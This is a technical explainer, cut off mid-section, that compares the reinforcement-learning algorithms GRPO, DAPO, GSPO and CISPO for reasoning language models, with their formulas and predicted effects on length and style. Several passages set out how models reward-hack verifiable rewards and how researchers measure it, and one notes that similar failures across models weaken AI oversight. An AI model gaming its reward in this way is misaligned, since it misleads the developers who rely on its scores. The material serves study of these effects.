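# GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO: do Chinese labs' reinforcement-learning algorithms produce models that behave differently?

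## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the four behaviours in question

GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO are algorithms for training large language models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Developers use them chiefly to make reasoning models, which write out their working, sometimes thousands of tokens of it (a token is a word or a piece of one), before they give an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to deploy this kind of training successfully. The four algorithms come from four Chinese developers:

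- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization): DeepSeek, 2024, in its DeepSeekMath paper.
- DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization): ByteDance with Tsinghua University, 2025.
- CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization): MiniMax, June 2025, with the model MiniMax-M1.
- GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization): Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025.

GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO work in mostly the same way and differ in a few terms of one formula. Researchers have studied at length whether those terms make training faster or more stable, but far fewer have asked whether they affect how the finished model behaves.

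### One training step

In reinforcement learning the model under training is the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. Take a question from Lambert's book: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The policy answers it several times, say eight. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the eight responses differ. Together they form a *group*. (Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, who trained a trillion-parameter model at Ant Group and three Chinese universities, sampled sixteen responses per question.)

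A short program then finds the final answer in each response and compares it with 77. It returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a score called a *verifiable reward*. For programming questions, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on known inputs. Neither program checks the model's working.

The algorithm then calculates each response's *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose two of the eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the scale.) Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including those in a false start that the response later corrected. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing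 from the question in that step.

The last part is the update itself. In its simplest form it changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Then the cycle starts again, often with the same questions, for hundreds or thousands of passes.

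In this basic form, the reward has no term for length, style or sound reasoning. Anything the model learns about these is a side effect of both which responses happened to score well and how the algorithm weights their tokens. With the same reward, only that weighting could make the four algorithms produce models that behave differently.

### Why the algorithms need ratios and clipping

Sampling long responses takes a great deal of computation, so trainers want more than one update from each batch. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common. Tang and colleagues at first split batches of 512 into mini-batches of 32, which gives sixteen updates per batch. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so the data are slightly out of date.

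The standard correction is the *importance ratio*, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling and has 0.15 now, the ratio is 1.5, and the update gives that token one and a half times the weight. On average, this corrects for the samples having come from an older policy. But in a single batch, a few ratios far from 1 can dominate the update and badly damage the policy. Large training systems have this problem even when they don't reuse samples, because the software that samples responses and the software that computes updates can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights.

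*Clipping* limits the damage. The usual form comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers developed on simulated robots and video games. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

with $\varepsilon$ at, say, 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the formula behaves like the plain update until the ratio passes 1.2. Beyond that the gradient is zero, and the token gets no further push upwards from this batch. For a token with a negative advantage the same happens below 0.8. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction.

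A fixed band restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token at 1% probability reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Lambert points out that some of the rare tokens that lose their gradient this way may be key reasoning steps. The four algorithms differ largely in how they handle this problem.

PPO's second component, which all four algorithms drop, is a *value model* trained alongside the policy. It predicts at every token how much reward the response will earn, and for language models it is usually another network of the same size as the policy. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, so each token can have its own advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the book's chapter on the algorithms, Lambert counts four models in a full PPO setup: the policy, the value model, a reward model, and a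 frozen reference copy of the policy. The reference copy is used for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting too far, and many recipes for reasoning now leave this penalty out. The value model takes a lot of memory, and researchers have no settled way to train one from a language model. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the group's average reward, and DAPO, GSPO and CISPO do the same. This removes the need for a second network, but the advantage no longer varies from token to token.

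### The four behaviours and how to measure them

**Reward hacking** is raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a formal version by Skalse and colleagues. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average measured reward of a policy and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

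$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement, but $\pi'$ is actually worse. Because the definition describes the rewards, a developer can use it to determine whether hacking is possible, but not whether a given training run will lead to it.

With verifiable rewards, reward hacking begins with a false positive, a wrong response that the checking program accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of how such errors affect training. In one, training is robust to them and any hacking was already in the base model, while in the other, training amplifies the hacking. A useful measure therefore has to separate the hacking that training added from what was already in the base model.

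Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They score each output with both the training reward and an independent judge, a much larger model that plays no part in the training reward of their main experiments. Their *reward hacking rate* is the share of outputs that the judge classes as hacking. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is that share among outputs that earn more training reward than the model's output did before reinforcement learning. If the second rate is higher, the gains in reward are concentrated on hacks, which suggests that training caused the hacking. A third measure, the *reward-oracle gap*, is the average change in the judge's quality score on a scale of 0 to 10. The typical sign of reward hacking is that training reward rises while the judge's score falls. The judge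 can also be wrong, and Yao and colleagues call it a proxy for human judgement.

This weakness is general. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that researchers mostly infer hacking from later evaluations, since they usually can't determine the true reward of a single response. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting loopholes. An earlier version of this approach used a hidden solution file, while *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known exploits into its test tasks so that a program can flag their use automatically. This method identifies the planted hacks with certainty but can't detect any others.

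**Verbosity** is using more tokens than a problem needs for the same correct answer. Average response length is a poor measure of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists three things that can make a model look inefficient: running out of its token budget, finishing with a wrong answer, and answering correctly at needless length. Only the last is verbosity. Tang and colleagues isolate it by counting tokens on the problems that all the models under comparison solve. This leaves out the hardest problems, where long reasoning may be justified, so the result applies to the easier problems in a test. Token counts are otherwise fairly safe to compare across developers. Different models split text into tokens differently, but *OckBench* (2025) ran several models' tokenizers over the same outputs and found that the totals varied by at most 10%.

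**Length exploitation** is growth in response length that occurs because the objective or the reward favours length itself. Verbosity describes a model at one moment and can have innocent causes, such as wordy training examples. Length exploitation is harder to establish because it is a claim about why responses grew during training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, distinguish two routes to longer responses. If a learned reward model favours long answers, the policy exploits that preference, which is ordinary reward hacking. If the reward is a correctness check, they attribute the growth to inefficient reasoning, in which the model reasons at ever greater length for a marginally better chance of being right. With the four algorithms, the objective is another possible cause, since it can give the tokens of long responses more or less weight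 even when the reward ignores length.

Growth in length alone does not show which of these is happening. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses on legal and financial tasks roughly doubled in length during training, and says this could be either useful elaboration or exploitation. Tang and colleagues look at easy questions that the model already gets right on its first attempt. Extra tokens can hardly improve correctness on these questions, and they call continued growth there "length inertia". The test is cleanest when the set of questions stays fixed. If researchers reselect the solved questions at each point in training, the set will include harder questions as the model improves, and those may need more tokens.

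**Reasoning style** covers recurring features of the reasoning text, such as self-checking, backtracking, step headings and switching between languages. Measuring it requires defining what counts as an instance of each feature, then counting instances by fixed rules or with a judge model. Tang and colleagues use a judge model to compare the clarity of reasoning texts in pairs, but they illustrate features such as self-verification, numbered steps and mock frustration ("brain fart") with quoted passages. These quotes show that the features occur, but not how often, so they can't be used to compare rates between algorithms. Tang and colleagues also suspect that the slangy asides come from internet forums in the pretraining data. If so, two models could differ in style because of their pretraining data rather than their reinforcement-learning algorithms.

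### Why the question matters

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several, but this protects against error only if the models fail on different things, and they may not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, note that a different provider or training procedure does not ensure independent behaviour. They compared 38 models in pairs, using text compression to measure how differently each pair writes. Pairs that differed more were less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, with a modest partial rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. Their study does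 not isolate the effect of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the choice between GRPO and, say, GSPO shapes behaviour, pairing a DeepSeek model with a Qwen model could gain a little independence from the labs' different algorithms. Otherwise, any independence has to come from the data, the rewards or the base models.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis of the objectives can show the direction of each one's effect, such as whether it gives long responses more weight, but not how large that effect is in a real run, where the data and the starting model also influence the result.

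The developers' own reports have the advantage of describing training on large models that the labs later released. But a developer introducing an algorithm chooses the baseline and the measurements, and mostly wants to show accuracy and stability.

Controlled comparisons change only the algorithm. Tang and colleagues, for example, ran all four from the same base model with the same data and learning rate. When the reward is correct, such an experiment can reveal differences in length, variety and style, but it gives the policy little to exploit. Testing for reward hacking requires a flawed reward. In one stress test, Yao and colleagues compared algorithms including GRPO and DAPO using a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. Such a large flaw makes differences easy to see, but the reward is unlike most that a lab would use on purpose.

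The labs' current training documents show whether each lab still uses the algorithm it is known for. If a lab has switched, the old algorithm cannot explain its new models. Finally, anyone can measure the output length, style and hacking of released models, which are the ones people actually use. But these models differ in base model, data and reward as well as algorithm, so a difference between two labs' models is not enough to show that the algorithm caused it.

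## How GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO compute an update

If we leave the KL penalty aside, all four algorithms compute an update of the same form. Xu (2025), in a post that explains CISPO through its gradient, writes it as a weighted sum over tokens:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_{i,t}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $o_i$ is the $i$-th response and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens. The policy gives probability $p_{i,t}$ to the $t$-th token of that response, given the question $q$ and the tokens before it. The weight $w_{i,t}$ sets how strongly that token counts and in which direction. It depends on the advantage, the importance ratio and how the algorithm averages over tokens.

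The original papers define an *objective* $\mathcal J(\theta)$, which training is meant to increase, and derive the update from its gradient. In the formulas below, $\mathbb E[\cdot]$ is the average over training questions and over groups of responses sampled from the old policy $\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}$.

### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Its objective is

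$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ belongs to a single token:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}^{\text{old}}},$$

where $p_{i,t}^{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability under the old policy.

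The min and clip terms are the ones from PPO, and they act on each token separately. The advantage $\hat A_i$ has no index $t$ because all tokens in a response share it:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. In the earlier example of two right answers among eight, the standard deviation is 0.433. Dividing by it turns the advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58.

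The last term is the KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength, and $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which gives this token the probability $p_{i,t}^{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}^{\text{ref}}}{p_{i,t}}-\log\frac{p_{i,t}^{\text{ref}}}{p_{i,t}}-1.$$

If both models give the token the same probability, $D_{i,t}$ is zero. If the policy gives it 0.2 and the reference model 0.1, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.19. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is about 0.31. The usual PPO setup for language models subtracts the penalty from the reward instead. DeepSeek moved the penalty into the objective to avoid complicating the advantage, though Lambert notes that GRPO implementations vary in where they apply it.

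The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages over the tokens of one response, and $1/G$ averages over the responses. Every response therefore has the same total weight whatever its length, which makes this a *response-level loss*.

In an example group of four responses, two are right and two are wrong, and each pair has one response of 200 tokens and one of 800. The rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token has a weight of 1/4 × 1/200 = 1/800 in a 200-token response and 1/4 × 1/800 = 1/3200 in an 800-token response. Both wrong answers get the same total downward push, but the long one spreads it over four times as many tokens.

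These weights apply while every ratio is still 1. Once the policy has moved, the weight of a token moves with its ratio, because the gradient of $\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_{i,t}$. Without the KL term, then,

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i}{G\,|o_i|}$$

as long as the clip does not act, and $w_{i,t}=0$ when it does.

The clip had almost no effect in the *DeepSeekMath* run because DeepSeek made only one update after each round of sampling. The policy being trained was therefore the same one that had generated the responses, so all ratios equalled 1 apart from numerical error. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, each of at most 1,024 tokens, and set $\beta$ to 0.04. The rewards came from a learned reward model, not an answer check. DeepSeek also tried a version in which the reward model scores every reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the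 normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it, so advantages can differ within a response. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all build on the simpler version with one score per response.

### The clip value in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and set the clip value $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Most reproductions use 0.2, which is the default in the open-source training library verl, according to its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page. *CE-GPPO* (2025) and *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) also use 0.2 for their GRPO baselines.

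In practice, a setting of 10 is much looser than 0.2. It puts the limits on the ratio at −9 and 11. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit has no effect. The upper limit affects a token in a well-scoring response only once the token has become eleven times as likely, which is impossible if its probability started above about 9%. DeepSeek describes the setting as crucial. Lower values can cut off the gradients of many tokens and make the model worse, while higher values may make training unstable.

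Clipping mattered more here than in *DeepSeekMath* because DeepSeek made several updates from each round of samples. It split each round's 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches, so the last mini-batch came from a policy fifteen updates old. It also lowered $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only drift since the last replacement. DeepSeek also argues that putting the penalty inside the reward may discourage long responses, because the penalty adds up over the whole response.

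The paper's formula for GRPO has a single ratio for the whole response, $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)/\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)$, where *DeepSeekMath* has one for each token. Taken literally, that ratio would be the product of thousands of token ratios and would vary widely. But DeepSeek cites *DeepSeekMath* for the algorithm and describes the clip as cutting off the gradients of tokens, so it probably used token ratios and shortened the notation.

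Whichever reading is right, a GRPO baseline with a clip value of 0.2 has a much tighter clip than DeepSeek reports for R1.

### DAPO

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team started from GRPO with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2. In *DAPO* (2025) they made four changes and removed the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Their objective is

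$$\mathcal J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_\text{low},\,1+\varepsilon_\text{high})\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 0<\text{number of correct responses in the group}<G.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in the group's responses. The ratio and the advantage are the same as in GRPO.

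DAPO sets separate lower and upper limits for the clip. It keeps $\varepsilon_\text{low}$ at 0.2 and raises $\varepsilon_\text{high}$ to 0.28, a change called *Clip-Higher*, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further. The difference is small in any one batch, where a token at 1% can rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2%. DAPO leaves the lower limit unchanged because widening it would let training push the probabilities of some tokens to zero, and the policy would then sample from a narrower range of responses.

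DAPO also replaces GRPO's two averages with a single average over all the tokens in the group. This is called a *token-level loss*. The group of four in the example has 2,000 tokens, so each token has a weight of 1/2000. An 800-token answer has a total weight of 2/5 and a 200-token answer 1/10, whereas GRPO gave each 1/4. The team wanted the policy to learn more from good long responses and to be penalized more for long rambling ones.

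The condition below the objective describes *dynamic sampling*. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because their advantages are zero, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. The questions used in each step therefore depend on how often the current policy solves them.

The fourth change is to the reward. Trainers have to cap the length of responses, and a response that hits the cap usually gets the same low reward as a wrong answer, even if its reasoning was sound. The team first tried leaving these truncated responses out of the loss altogether. They then added *soft overlong punishment*, a penalty that grows as a response approaches the cap:

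$$R_\text{length}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_\text{free}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{|y|-L_\text{free}}{L_\text{max}-L_\text{free}}, & L_\text{free}<|y|\le L_\text{max}\\[8pt] -1, & |y|>L_\text{max}\end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response, $L_\text{max}$ is the cap of 20,480 tokens and $L_\text{free}$ is 16,384 tokens, the longest a response can be without a penalty. The penalty is −0.5 at 18,432 tokens, halfway through the 4,096-token penalty zone, and −1 at the cap.

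The penalty is added to a correctness reward of +1 or −1. (GRPO's normalisation makes +1 and −1 equivalent to 1 and 0 when the reward has no other term.) A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5. If it shares a group with a short right answer and two short wrong ones, the rewards are 0.5, 1, −1 and −1, and the advantages are about +0.70, +1.26, −0.98 and −0.98. The long right answer still gains probability, but less than the short one does. A right answer at the length cap scores 0 and a short wrong answer scores −1, so the penalty can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

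In their experiments, the team sampled 16 responses for each of 512 questions and made 16 updates from every such batch.

### GSPO

DAPO keeps GRPO's token ratios, which Alibaba's Qwen team considers the underlying mistake. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that importance sampling corrects for out-of-date samples by averaging over many draws from the same distribution. Each position in a response has only one draw, the token that the policy picked. They argue that the ratio of that one token corrects nothing and adds noise, which builds up over long responses. Since the reward is given for the whole response, they want the ratio to be computed for the whole response as well.

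Their ratio is

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}=\exp\left(\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\log\rho_{i,t}\right).$$

The fraction in brackets is the ratio of the complete response's probabilities under the two policies. It equals the product of all the token ratios, and the exponent $1/|o_i|$ turns that product into a geometric mean. Without the exponent, the value would depend heavily on the response's length. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the product is about 2.7, while the geometric mean is 1.001.

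The objective is then shorter than GRPO's:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_\text{low},\,1+\varepsilon_\text{high})\,\hat A_i\big)\right],$$

with the same advantage as before. (The paper prints a single $\varepsilon$ in the formula but uses two values in its experiments.) Differentiating gives each token the weight

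$$w_{i,t}=\frac{s_i\,\hat A_i}{G\,|o_i|}.$$

This is GRPO's weight with $s_i$ in place of $\rho_{i,t}$. The averaging is still response-level, so in the group of four the starting weights are again 1/800 and 1/3200. But all tokens in a response now have the same weight, however much any one token's probability has changed, and the clip keeps or drops the whole response.

Because $s_i$ is an average over many tokens, it stays very close to 1, so the limits have to be tight. Zheng and colleagues set $\varepsilon_\text{low}$ to 0.0003 and $\varepsilon_\text{high}$ to 0.0004. They made four updates per batch and compared GSPO with a GRPO baseline whose limits were 0.2 and 0.27. GSPO's limits still allow large changes in the probability of a whole response. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches the upper limit when its total probability has grown by about half, and a response of 10,000 tokens reaches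 it when its total probability has grown about 55-fold. Even so, GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in their runs.

These values have not always worked for other groups. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Meta's large comparison of training recipes, reports that limits around 0.0001 worked poorly in its setting, while limits of 0.004 and above worked well. Small adjustments within that higher range made little difference.

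Zheng and colleagues omit the KL term from their formulas "for brevity", so it is unclear from the formulas whether they trained with one. Two software guides, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* and SWIFT's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* page, set the KL coefficient to zero for reproducing GSPO. SWIFT cites a comment in verl's code repository as its source.

The paper also defines a variant, GSPO-token, which lets a trainer give different parts of a response different advantages. If all the advantages in a response are equal, GSPO-token produces the same updates as GSPO.

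### CISPO

MiniMax developed CISPO to address a problem with rare tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes early GRPO runs in which the model failed to develop long reasoning, and attributes the failure to clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often open a new line of reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. After the first update on a batch, their ratios already exceeded the limit, so they contributed no gradient to the remaining updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch and found DAPO's higher limit less effective under those conditions.

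CISPO therefore limits the size of a token's weight and never sets it to zero:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\operatorname{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\,\hat A_i\,\log p_{i,t}\right],$$

$$\hat\rho_{i,t}=\operatorname{clip}\big(\rho_{i,t},\ 1-\varepsilon_\text{low},\ 1+\varepsilon_\text{high}\big).$$

As in DAPO, $N$ is the number of tokens in the group. The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*: the software computes the value of $\hat\rho_{i,t}$ but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient then comes only from the logarithm, and the weight is

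$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\hat\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i}{N}.$$

In GRPO and DAPO, the gradient comes from the ratio itself. When the clip replaces the ratio with a fixed limit such as 1.2, the gradient is zero and the token drops out of the update. CISPO keeps the token in the update, with its weight held at the limit. For tokens within the limits, CISPO and DAPO compute the same weight.

MiniMax shows the connection with a general formula that multiplies each token's term by a mask $M_{i,t}$. With the mask always at 1, the formula is CISPO. The following mask brings back the clipping of GRPO and DAPO:

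$$M_{i,t}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A_i>0 \text{ and } \rho_{i,t}>1+\varepsilon_\text{high},\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A_i<0 \text{ and } \rho_{i,t}<1-\varepsilon_\text{low},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CISPO also differs from GRPO and DAPO when a token in a wrong answer has become much more likely since sampling. GRPO and DAPO push the token down in proportion to its full ratio, however large, while CISPO caps the ratio. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which compares CISPO with a rival method closer to PPO, describes CISPO as milder in this case. It describes CISPO as more aggressive when a token in a right answer has become less likely, because a lower limit would raise that token's weight above its true ratio. This second point does not apply to MiniMax's own training, where the researchers set $\varepsilon_\text{low}$ so large that there was no lower limit.

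Capping the weights slightly biases the gradient, as MiniMax acknowledges, because the largest ratios no longer count in full. The company doesn't give a number for the upper limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tried 4, 5 and 8 and found no significant difference in performance. For DAPO, however, the choice of upper limit changed the performance that training eventually reached.

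CISPO takes its advantage from GRPO and its token-level loss, dynamic sampling and length penalty from DAPO. It has no KL penalty. When MiniMax extended the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of responses began to collapse into garbled text. Wrong responses were lengthening faster than right ones, and the token-level loss gave their long endings heavy negative weight. MiniMax responded by mixing in a response-level loss, lowering the upper clipping limit and stopping repetitive responses early. It therefore trained the 80,000-token version of M1 with a somewhat different objective from the one above.

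### One token under each algorithm

For example, a right answer might have an advantage of +1, and one of its tokens, perhaps "Wait", might rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.03 during the first few updates on a batch. If the probabilities of the other tokens don't change, this token's ratio is 3 and every other token's ratio is 1.

GRPO with the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 drops the token's gradient, because its ratio of 3 is above the limit of 1.2. DAPO drops it too, because its limit is 1.28. Both still train on the rest of the response. CISPO with an upper limit of 5 keeps the token and gives it three times the weight of its neighbours. GRPO with the $\varepsilon$ of 10 that DeepSeek used for R1 does the same, because the limit is then 11.

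Under GSPO, the result depends on the length of the response. With 1,000 tokens, $s_i$ is $3^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0011, which is above the limit of 1.0004. GSPO therefore drops all 1,000 tokens, including the 999 whose probabilities have not changed. With 3,000 tokens, $s_i$ is about 1.00037, so GSPO keeps the whole response and gives "Wait" the same weight as every other token. GSPO starts keeping the response at about 2,750 tokens with Zheng and colleagues' limits, and at about 275 tokens with the looser limit of 1.004. In a real run, the probabilities of the other tokens also change, some up and some down, and $s_i$ reflects the average change.

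If the same token is in a wrong answer, with an advantage of −1, its rise from 0.01 to 0.03 was in the wrong direction, and GRPO, DAPO and CISPO all push its probability back down with a weight of 3. If it had risen to 0.10, GRPO and DAPO would use a weight of 10 and CISPO a weight of 5. If it had instead fallen from 0.03 to 0.01, its ratio of 1/3 would be below the usual lower limit of 0.8 in GRPO and DAPO, so the token would add nothing to their updates. CISPO would still push it down, with a weight of 1/3. GSPO would drop the whole response, even at 3,000 tokens, because its lower limit is tighter than its upper one.

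### Different algorithms under the same names

These formulas come from the developers' papers. Software libraries and secondary sources often attach the same names to something else.

The name "GRPO" varies the most in meaning. By default, Hugging Face's TRL library leaves out the factor $1/|o_i|$ and sets the KL coefficient to zero. The verl library averages the loss over all tokens by default, as DAPO does, and its documentation notes that the original paper used a response-level loss. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists "dapo" as the default loss type. AReaL's *grpo series* page describes the original GRPO as normalising advantages across the whole batch, but *DeepSeekMath* normalises them within each group. AReaL's default settings also remove the length normalisation.

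An experimenter who selects "GRPO" in one of these libraries may therefore be training without a KL penalty or the response-level loss. That run may differ from a DAPO run only in the upper clip limit, dynamic sampling and the length penalty, so a null result would provide little evidence about the effect of loss averaging.

MiniMax's formulas for CISPO use a ratio for each token and normalise the advantage within the group, although some secondary sources describe it as a sequence-level method or as one that normalises advantages across the batch. *CE-GPPO* and *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* both used a "CISPO" baseline with lower and upper limits of 0.2, and credited the method to Cui and colleagues instead of MiniMax. In that version, the token whose probability tripled in the example keeps its gradient, but with a weight of 1.2 instead of 3.

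The table gives the versions in the developers' own papers.

| | Ratio level | What clipping removes | Loss averaging | KL penalty | Length term in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | The gradient of single tokens beyond the limits (0.2 in most reproductions, 10 in R1's first stage) | Response-level | Yes: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in R1 | None |
| DAPO | Token | The gradient of single tokens beyond the limits (0.2 below, 0.28 above) | Token-level | None | Soft overlong punishment |
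| GSPO | Whole response, normalised for length | The gradient of whole responses beyond the limits (0.0003 below, 0.0004 above) | Response-level | Absent from the formulas; zero in library recipes | None |
| CISPO | Token | Only the part of a token's weight above the upper limit; every token keeps a gradient | Token-level, later mixed with response-level | None | DAPO's length penalty |

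## What the mathematics predicts about length, exploration and exploitation

At the first update on a batch, every importance ratio is 1, so all tokens in a response have the same weight. Response $i$ then contributes

$$w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q),\qquad w_i=\frac{\hat A_i}{G\,|o_i|}\ \text{(GRPO, GSPO)}\quad\text{or}\quad w_i=\frac{\hat A_i}{N}\ \text{(DAPO, CISPO)}.$$

The predictions about length come mainly from the divisor, and those about exploration come from clipping, which only matters in the later updates on the same batch.

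### Dividing by response length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by response length makes wrong answers longer. The exact gradient of the expected reward weights each response's log-probability by its advantage, without dividing by length. Dividing by length reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers, so training discourages them less than short ones. Among right answers, training reinforces short ones more strongly.

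Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response length and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. The Dr. GRPO paper compares the two algorithms by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with each on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, using a verifiable reward. Responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer and Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter on five test sets. The paper plots these lengths but doesn't give the numbers. A second comparison, on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, gave a similar result.

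This supports the prediction, but the experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the length divisor. The same divisor may also have affected earlier studies of other algorithms. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also measured the length of responses from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Right answers averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones before training and 1.65 times as long after. If the divisor had lengthened wrong answers in particular, as predicted, this ratio should have risen, though the averages leave out truncated responses, which could hide some of the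 effect. The researchers suggest that wrong answers are longer simply because hard questions need longer reasoning and also produce more errors.

### Why removing the divisor can also lengthen responses

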